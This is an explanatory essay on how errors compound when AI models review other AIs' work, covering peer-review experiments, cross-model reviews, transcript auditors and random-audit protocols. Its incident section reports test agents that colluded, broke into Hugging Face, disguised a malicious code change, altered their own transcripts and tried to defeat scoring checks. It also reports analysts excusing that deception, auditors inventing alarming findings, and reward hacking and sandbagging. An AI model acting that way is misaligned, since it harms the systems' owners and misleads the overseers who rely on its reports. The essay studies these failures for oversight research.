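An agent can adopt another agent's wrong answer even when it has enough evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents enough evidence to answer a question, then added a message from another agent. Of 2,667 answers that the agents got right without the message, 297 (11.1%) became wrong with it. The researchers examined 82 of these changes and found that the agent had adopted the message's wrong answer in 77. Neither having the agent answer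 before it saw the message nor telling it to give priority to the evidence prevented this. Withholding every message would have been worse, because correct messages helped agents that would otherwise have been wrong. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges with tools for checking the work themselves often abandoned a correct verdict after reading a false note from an earlier reviewer.

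The result also depends on which model reviews which. In *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after seeing Mistral's solutions. The second time, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong.

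## AI peer review from first review to final decision

Academic peer review is a much older chain than those built from AI agents, and conferences record what people decide at each stage. At a machine learning conference, several researchers first review a paper independently. The authors respond in a *rebuttal*, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an *area chair* decides whether to accept it. The authors are the reporter, since they describe their own results and want them to look good, and the area chair is the judge.

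Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had AI models carry out all four stages for 1,404 papers submitted to six such conferences between 2021 and 2025. They then compared the results with the recorded human judgments. Their panels had up to eight reviewers from different model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. Few other experiments follow a report through so many handoffs, though the conferences had made their real decisions long before the experiment.

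Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. The models did much worse as a panel. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models' scoring errors, measured against human ratings, were two to four times as correlated with one another as human reviewers' errors were.

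### Why eight reviewers count as fewer than three

As with AI judging panels, adding reviewers doesn't reduce the errors they share. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer are equally accurate alone, and the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.1 for people and 0.35 for AI models. These values are invented, but their ratio is within the range that Wei and colleagues found. By the formula used for judging panels, eight AI reviewers would be equivalent to 2.3 independent reviewers, or 2.7 human reviewers. Sixteen AI reviewers would be equivalent to 3.1 human reviewers, and an unlimited number to only 3.6.

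The correlation between the models' errors doesn't reflect any bias that is the same for every paper. If all eight models scored every paper one point too high, their errors would be no more correlated than before. That bias wouldn't affect decisions at a conference that accepts the top quarter of its papers, but it would at a journal with a fixed passing score.

AI reviewers differ widely in how harsh they are overall. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested four models on 200 articles that leading journals had already published. About three quarters of the AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% depending on the model. An editor can't use a model that gives every article the same verdict to identify the weak ones. A human reviewer who didn't know an article had been published might have asked for major revisions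 too. Models can differ this much in severity and still misjudge the same papers.

AI reviewers may make the same errors partly because they look for problems in the same parts of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports that human reviewers find more of the weaknesses they report in a paper's first five pages, while AI reviewers find the most well into the appendix and continue past page 30, where people raise almost no concerns. Eight models that read this way could produce long, varied lists of minor problems and all miss the same flaw in the main argument.

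### Agreement that adds no accuracy

Wei and colleagues found that the AI reviewers converged over the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision, but kept their shared errors. To see how this can happen, suppose a paper deserves a 5.5 and four reviewers give it 5, 6, 7 and 8. If each reads the others' reviews and moves halfway to the average, the scores become 5.75, 6.25, 6.75 and 7.25, but the average stays at 6.5, one point too high.

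But the spread has halved. Before the discussion, an area chair who treated the four scores as independent and allowed a margin of two standard errors would have put the paper between 5.2 and 7.8. Afterward, the same method gives a range of 5.9 to 7.1, which no longer includes the right answer. The area chair would do better to estimate the uncertainty from the pre-discussion scores, though that can't detect an error that all four reviewers made from the start.

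The rebuttal can add errors because it gives the reporter another chance to influence the reviewers. *ReviewerToo* (2025) describes AI reviewers that performed worse after rebuttals, possibly because they deferred too much to the authors. If several models defer to the same reply, their scores will move in the same direction, and the area chair may take this as a sign that the authors have answered the criticism.

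In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues gave nine AI models the area chair's job. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but most of them rejected it when they read the human reviews.

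If nine deciders made independent errors and each disagreed with the conference half the time, all nine would disagree with it on only 0.2% of papers. So even the 5.8% reflects something the deciders had in common, such as the reviews they read or their own habits.

An editor who believed that each of the nine deciders was right 75% of the time, and that their errors were independent, would expect about one in 20,000 unanimous verdicts to be wrong. In the experiment, at least 11.2% of the unanimous verdicts based on AI reviews differed from the conference's decision, and the share was higher if the nine were not unanimous on every paper. An editor who took their agreement as confirmation would be far too confident.

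The comparison between the two kinds of review favors the human ones, because the conference's area chairs had read the same human reviews before they decided. If those reviewers misjudged a paper, they could mislead both the area chairs and the AI deciders, and their shared error would count as agreement. A fairer test would give the AI deciders reviews from people who had no part in the original decision.

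Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Discouraging conformity may fail because telling reviewers to disagree gives them no new evidence, so their scores spread out but the average gets no closer to the truth. Pointing out a missed weakness does add evidence, but every reviewer gets the same evidence, so it could make the panel better informed without making its members more independent.

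### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often fail in the same way, which limits how much a more diverse panel can help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

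Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more correlated errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their providers and architectures differed. If a panel consists of each company's best model, its members are therefore likely to have similar weaknesses.

Some of this correlation may come from the questions. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analyzed 27,842 test items and found a median agreement between models of 0.498 after allowing for chance. When Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each item, the median correlation was −0.018, close to zero. Most of the models' joint failures were therefore consistent with some questions being hard for all of them. In a later test of ten models, a small positive correlation remained between model families.

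An area chair can't count on reviewers' shared errors to cancel, whatever their cause, but the cause does affect the choice of remedy, because using a different model won't help much with a question that is hard for every model. Adjustments for question difficulty also usually estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every AI model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult, and the adjustment will remove the correlation that a judge should worry about. Wei and colleagues' comparison partly avoids this problem, because their human reviewers read the same papers and made less correlated errors.

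Shared preferences also make a panel easier to manipulate, because an author who finds a style that one reviewer likes may not need a different style for the others. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, describe a "hivemind effect" of excessive agreement among AI reviewers, both on one paper and across papers. They also found that having an AI model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers without changing the scientific results.

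### A second review from another model

Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a model from another company reviews an AI's work better than a new session of the same model does. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, split equally among code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and new sessions of Claude then reviewed the work, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

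| Two reviews by | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

(The last row leaves out one piece of work because a session failed. On the remaining 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82, or 56.6%.)

The mixed pair's 14-point advantage over two Claude reviews is statistically significant. But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews would gain about 10 of the 14 points. The other 4 points, from mixing the models, could be chance. The experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different reviewer from that of using a better one.

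Using a different model as the reviewer didn't guarantee better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a third company, did no better than a fresh session of Claude. Having Claude review its work a second time in the same session was worse than either, and was the only arrangement that scored significantly below a single review in a fresh session.

The models in the mixed pair still missed many of the same errors. Claude found 37% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65.

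Claude and GPT-5.4 may also have different strengths as reviewers. On a score that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, Claude did slightly better on code (40.7% to 37.2%) and GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials (42.1% to 24.5%), although Song didn't test these differences for significance. A reviewer from another company can also introduce errors. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool Claude had mentioned didn't exist. A judge who had never heard of it might accept the correction.

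The headline figure probably overstates the mixed pair's advantage. It comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all the runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Also, most of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English, while the list of planted errors was in Korean. The matching program relied partly on shared keywords, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found.

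### AI reviews that beat the experts'

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, are much more favorable to AI reviewers. They used 124 papers that scholars had submitted to a Harvard service for feedback before publication, and 134 reviews by paid experts. Most of the scholars who answered a survey rated the quality of their expert review high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper in two setups, one with the experts' guidelines and no tools, and the other with specially written instructions and web search.

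AI and human judges compared the reviews without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's. The AI's reviews did better than the experts' on every criterion King and Worthington measured, cited no fabricated sources, and made incorrect claims about a third as often.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which King and Worthington chose because it comes from a different family than Claude. Elliot Kim and colleagues' results suggest this safeguard is weaker than it sounds, since two accurate models may overvalue the same kind of review. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked claims in the reviews against the papers, and had former journal editors judge a sample. The editors' preference for the AI reviews is the most convincing of these results because it doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

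Other comparisons are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In Hamroun's experiment, four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the serious flaws planted in published articles. Those misses are clearer evidence of AI error than disagreements about scores, because a planted flaw doesn't depend on a human reviewer's opinion.

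Human opinion is an imperfect standard for Wei and colleagues' study. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, two such committees would disagree on about 25% of all submissions. A second human committee might therefore also have disagreed with the conference in some of the cases where all nine AI deciders did.

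Using human reviews as the standard can also make a shared insight look like a shared error. Seungone Kim, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that 26% of the problems AI reviewers raised were ones that no human reviewer mentioned. If eight models all notice a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, their low scores count as eight correlated errors. Wei and colleagues' main measure of missed weaknesses likewise gives no credit for concerns that only the AI models raised.

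The AI models could also look better than they are if they remember the papers they review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers that the conference ICLR had already decided on. It recognized 28 of them and none of 20 invented titles. A model that remembers a paper may also know that it became influential, which would bring its verdict closer to the conference's. The models that Wei and colleagues tested might therefore agree less with human decisions on new papers.

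### Good reviewers in a poor panel

King and Worthington compared individual reviews, while Wei and colleagues' critical findings concern panels, so both can be right. Seungone Kim and colleagues found both patterns in the same data. They had 45 scientists rate the correctness, importance and evidence of 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for the human reviewers'. Part of that gap may arise because the instructions limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms each, while people made nearly nine on average. Reviewers who name only their main concerns may be more likely to choose the same ones.

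Suppose a paper has ten real weaknesses. A human reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each one, independently of other reviewers. An AI reviewer cannot see four of them but has a five-in-six chance of finding each of the other six.

| Reviewers | Average number of weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| One human | 3.0 |
| One AI | 5.0 |
| Three humans | 6.6 |
| Eight AIs | 6.0 |
| Two humans and one AI | 7.6 |

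The AI is easily the best single reviewer, but eight AIs find fewer weaknesses than three people do, because the AIs all miss the same four. The eight reviews would also look thorough to an area chair, who would see the same six problems repeatedly and have no reason to suspect four more. Replacing one of the three humans with an AI gives the best result in the table. AAAI, another AI conference, did something similar in 2026 when it added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

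The numbers in this example are invented, but reviews at real conferences have started to overlap more. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used AI models to extract and match the criticisms in reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. The number of criticisms per review hardly changed, but a third review added only 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12. Three reviews together still raised 19.0 different criticisms, compared with 19.9 the year before, so the loss to an area chair is small.

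AI use seems to explain part of the increase. When a detector flagged two reviews of a paper as AI-generated or AI-edited, their overlap was 4.5 points higher than that of two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Either the detector missed some AI use or something else was making reviews more alike.

The best evidence on real decisions comes from a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, a conference with more than 24,000 papers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Sunnie Kim, Wesley Deng and colleagues (2026) assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that allowed limited help. The assigned policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But the two groups may not have behaved very differently, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey said they had used AI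 anyway. Average scores would also stay the same if AI made the reviewers of one paper too generous and those of another too harsh.

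## An incident investigation that relied on AI analysts

The peer review experiments had a record of human decisions to check the AI verdicts against. People investigating a large group of AI agents may have no such record, and too much material to create one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

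OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on OpenAI's premises, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 novels.

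The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysts often managed large trees of sub-agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

### From the agents' records to the public

The agents under investigation were the reporters in this chain, the AI analysts were the reviewers, and the three investigators were the judges. The agents' transcripts recorded what they did and how they explained it to themselves, so anyone who read them got the agents' side of the story along with the facts. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them, apparently as tests. Once the investigators published, their readers became judges too, with even less access to the evidence.

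The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. But an AI analyst had usually picked the passages, so most of this evidence had also reached them through the analysts.

The analysts weren't clearly independent of the attacking agents, either. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts. The rest ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't question. METR noticed no case of an analyst lying but couldn't rule it out. It also suspected that reading so many transcripts about agents working together might make an analyst more inclined to collude with them.

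OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the public report, and it gave feedback on emphasis and tone. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so some of the others are only paraphrased. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

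### The malicious code change

GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators therefore worried that its summaries might be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or might exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The agents often wrote as if they belonged to a well-run organization with teams and deadlines, so an analyst who believed them would overrate their coordination.

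In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's account of the episode didn't clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive, and the investigators call the account substantially misleading.

They then had another analyst review the episode. According to Albergotti and a footnote in the investigators' report, this analyst suggested that the original account had, if anything, overstated the concern. The analyst reasoned that the agent had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board, and that as far as the agent knew, it might also have had the repository owner's approval. But the other agents had no authority to approve anything, and many of them were taking part in the attack.

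The review therefore made the bias worse. Suppose, using invented scores, that the episode deserved 9 out of 10 for seriousness, the original account implied 6 and the follow-up implied 5. The bias would then have grown from 3 points to 4. If the follow-up analyst had averaged the original account with its own reading, that reading must have been below 5, and so more lenient than the account it was reviewing. The investigators give this case as an example, so it doesn't show how often a second analyst increased the bias. They found no specific evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose.

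The story changed again in Albergotti's column. The investigators had written that the analysts "often" adopted the agents' perspective, and that they worried this made the summaries too charitable. Albergotti wrote that the analysts did so "sometimes", and presented the charitable accounts as a finding rather than a worry. The column also left out the possible approval from the repository's owner, which was the less absurd of the follow-up analyst's two reasons.

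### What the investigators could correct

The investigators corrected the account of the code change, which appears in the final report among the strongest known examples of agents deceiving people. They also checked other results by hand where they could and changed their prompts, which somewhat improved the analysts' work. Some errors took a while to find. One analyst omitted a lot of data from an early draft of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

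The investigators also corrected a large omission that the analysts hadn't caused. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they and OpenAI traced messages about the attack back to their authors, they found that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI provided a much fuller set for the third visit, and the investigators learned only then that some agents had altered their records.

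How well they could check the analysts depended on the kind of work.

| Analysts' task | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate when each action happened | Exact times for 20 actions, from OpenAI | Usually within seconds or a few minutes |
| Find the authors of 15 messages in the early set of transcripts | A more detailed search by OpenAI | Analyst found 3, OpenAI found 6 |
| Find altered records | Cases the investigators knew about | Missed several, including one by the agent that started the message board |
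| Classify why agents joined the attack | No careful inspection | Unknown |
| Describe how deceptive the agents were | Reading of selected passages | At least one misleading account, overall bias unknown |

The first three rows had right answers to compare the analysts' work with. To measure how charitable the summaries were, the investigators would have needed episodes that a person had read in full and judged before seeing the analyst's account, and they had none. In the chain model, finding a lean of 10 points took 32 direct checks. If Albergotti's estimate is about right, 32 whole transcripts would be as long as 250 novels. Single episodes would be much shorter, but the investigators found that passages were hard to understand without a lot of context.

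Without such a set, they also couldn't tell how much bias a new prompt had removed, or whether it had made the analysts too harsh. Agreement between analysts wouldn't have been enough to tell, since both analysts in the code-change case erred in the same direction.

This bias would affect some of the report's conclusions more than others. It would hardly change the reported number of messages. But the report also concludes that agents rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, and a charitable analyst would give that impression even if it were false. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, and their own monitoring for severe deception, which was still under way, had found nothing notable. This supports the conclusion somewhat, but less so if their monitors were lenient in the same way.

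Bias in the AI analysts' work could also have affected the conclusion that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test worked, rather than to steal answers. The analysts classified the reasoning of 100 agents and found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scoring, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

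The estimates also depended heavily on definitions. The final analysis found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Not every error favored the agents. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, but only three to six were real.

The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But no human team could have read the material in six days, so the realistic alternative was to know much less about the incident. A somewhat charitable account can still be better than that, as long as readers know which parts to distrust.

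### AI auditors on transcripts with human labels

One way to measure an AI auditor's errors is to test it on transcripts that people have already labeled. METR (2025) released such a collection, called MALT, nine months before the attack. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these, judged 1,014 harmless, and found problem behavior in the other 1,676, mostly related to *reward hacking* (cheating to get a better score) or *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming).

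An auditor that flags more transcripts catches more bad ones but also raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison uses the same false-alarm rate for every auditor. When auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October with some of the same models and some newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

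Sandbagging is probably harder to catch because it can look like an honest failure. METR found that auditors needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but that seeing it made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code. An auditor that relies on an agent's reasoning also has more opportunity to be persuaded by it, although the MALT tests didn't measure that.

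The high detection rates may not hold in a real incident. METR found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce some, then had another model remove references to the instructions from Claude's reasoning. Many of the resulting examples were obvious. METR considers a good score on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

More importantly, these tests measure whether an auditor can spot bad behavior, not whether it describes that behavior fairly. The analyst in the code-change case had found the episode and written it up, so a detection test might have counted that as a success. To measure an auditor's leniency, people would have to rate how serious each episode was and compare their ratings with those implied by the auditor's account. Hall and Thompson also ask whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company,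 but they have only begun studying this.

An auditor can also be too harsh. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to find hidden behaviors in other models. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, or on whether the auditor identified a planted behavior, auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models without hidden behaviors to keep false alarms low. A developer who rewarded an overly charitable analyst for suspicion could easily make it too suspicious.

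### What false alarms do to the people who read them

A false-alarm rate of 5% produces few false alarms on MALT because most of the transcripts that people reviewed contained bad behavior. At that rate, an auditor that caught 85% of the bad transcripts would raise about 1,425 correct alarms and 51 false ones.

If a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, the same auditor would raise 85 correct alarms and 495 false ones. At 20 minutes per alarm, a person would need about 193 hours to check them all, and would find nothing wrong in six cases out of seven. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of Hall and Thompson's work, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. The auditor in this example would produce that ratio if about 4% of transcripts were bad.

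A human judge who keeps getting false alarms from the auditor may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more AI-written code as they gained experience, and something similar could happen here. If the judge wrongly dismissed one real case in five, the chain would catch 68 of the 100 bad transcripts instead of 85.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is. If the auditor's error rates are known, the share of bad transcripts is

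(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.8% of transcripts, so the estimate is (5.8 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. But if the auditor wrongly flagged 6% of the company's harmless transcripts, instead of the 5% it flagged in testing, the estimate would rise to about 2.2%, more than twice the true figure. When bad behavior is rare, a small change in the auditor's false-alarm rate can look like a large change in the agents' behavior.

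### Random review of what the auditor passed

A judge can avoid relying on error rates from an old test by checking some of the cases the auditor let through. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (May 2026) proposes a protocol, still untested, in which the judge checks the flagged answers and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the model that submits the answers nor the auditor gets the result in advance.

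Suppose the model submits 1,000 answers and the auditor flags 100. The judge reviews those, plus 45 of the other 900, and finds that 9 of those 45 are bad. Since 45 is 5% of 900, each answer in the sample stands for 20, so the auditor has missed about 180 bad answers. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 300.

Suppose also that 80 of the flagged answers are bad. An engineer who looked only at the flags would think the auditor was doing well, because four out of five flags were right. The random sample gives an estimate of 260 bad answers in total, of which the auditor caught only 31%. Without weighting, the estimated share of bad answers among all 1,000 would be 61% (89 of the 145 the judge reviewed) instead of 26%.

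Any bias in the judge also affects the figure of 180. If the judge recognizes only 60% of bad answers, the sample contained 15 bad answers rather than 9, and the auditor missed about 300. If the judge recognizes every bad answer but also marks a tenth of the good ones as bad, the 9 might be 5 bad answers and 4 good ones, and the auditor missed only about 100. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the judge's opinion more precisely. Hiding the auditor's flags and comments from the judge would probably help, given how strongly people follow an AI's answer when they see it first.

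Random review can also change how the model behaves during training, since a bad answer that the auditor missed and the judge finds can count against both the model and the auditor. In this example, the judge sees about a third of the bad answers (89 of an estimated 260), so even with a perfect judge, the penalty for a bad answer would have to be about three times what the model gains from it to deter the model. A good auditor raises the share that the judge sees, but one that flagged good answers more often than bad ones could remove the deterrent.

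Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model agents that can hide evidence of misconduct. Rare random audits can deter misconduct in their model if the evidence survives and agents can't learn in advance which cases will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make misconduct harder to hide or less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping. Stronger audits also lead the agents that still misbehave to hide their misconduct better. Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face attack, where agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and worked hard to defeat it, although OpenAI's scoring included no such check. Misconduct that an agent successfully hides will look harmless to the judge, so the estimate from the random sample will be too low.

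The three investigators could have reviewed a random sample of the transcript passages that their analysts hadn't flagged. They did read some randomly chosen passages, but published no estimate of how much the analysts had missed. They would also have needed to review a random sample of the analysts' summaries to find cases like the code change, which an analyst noticed but described too kindly.
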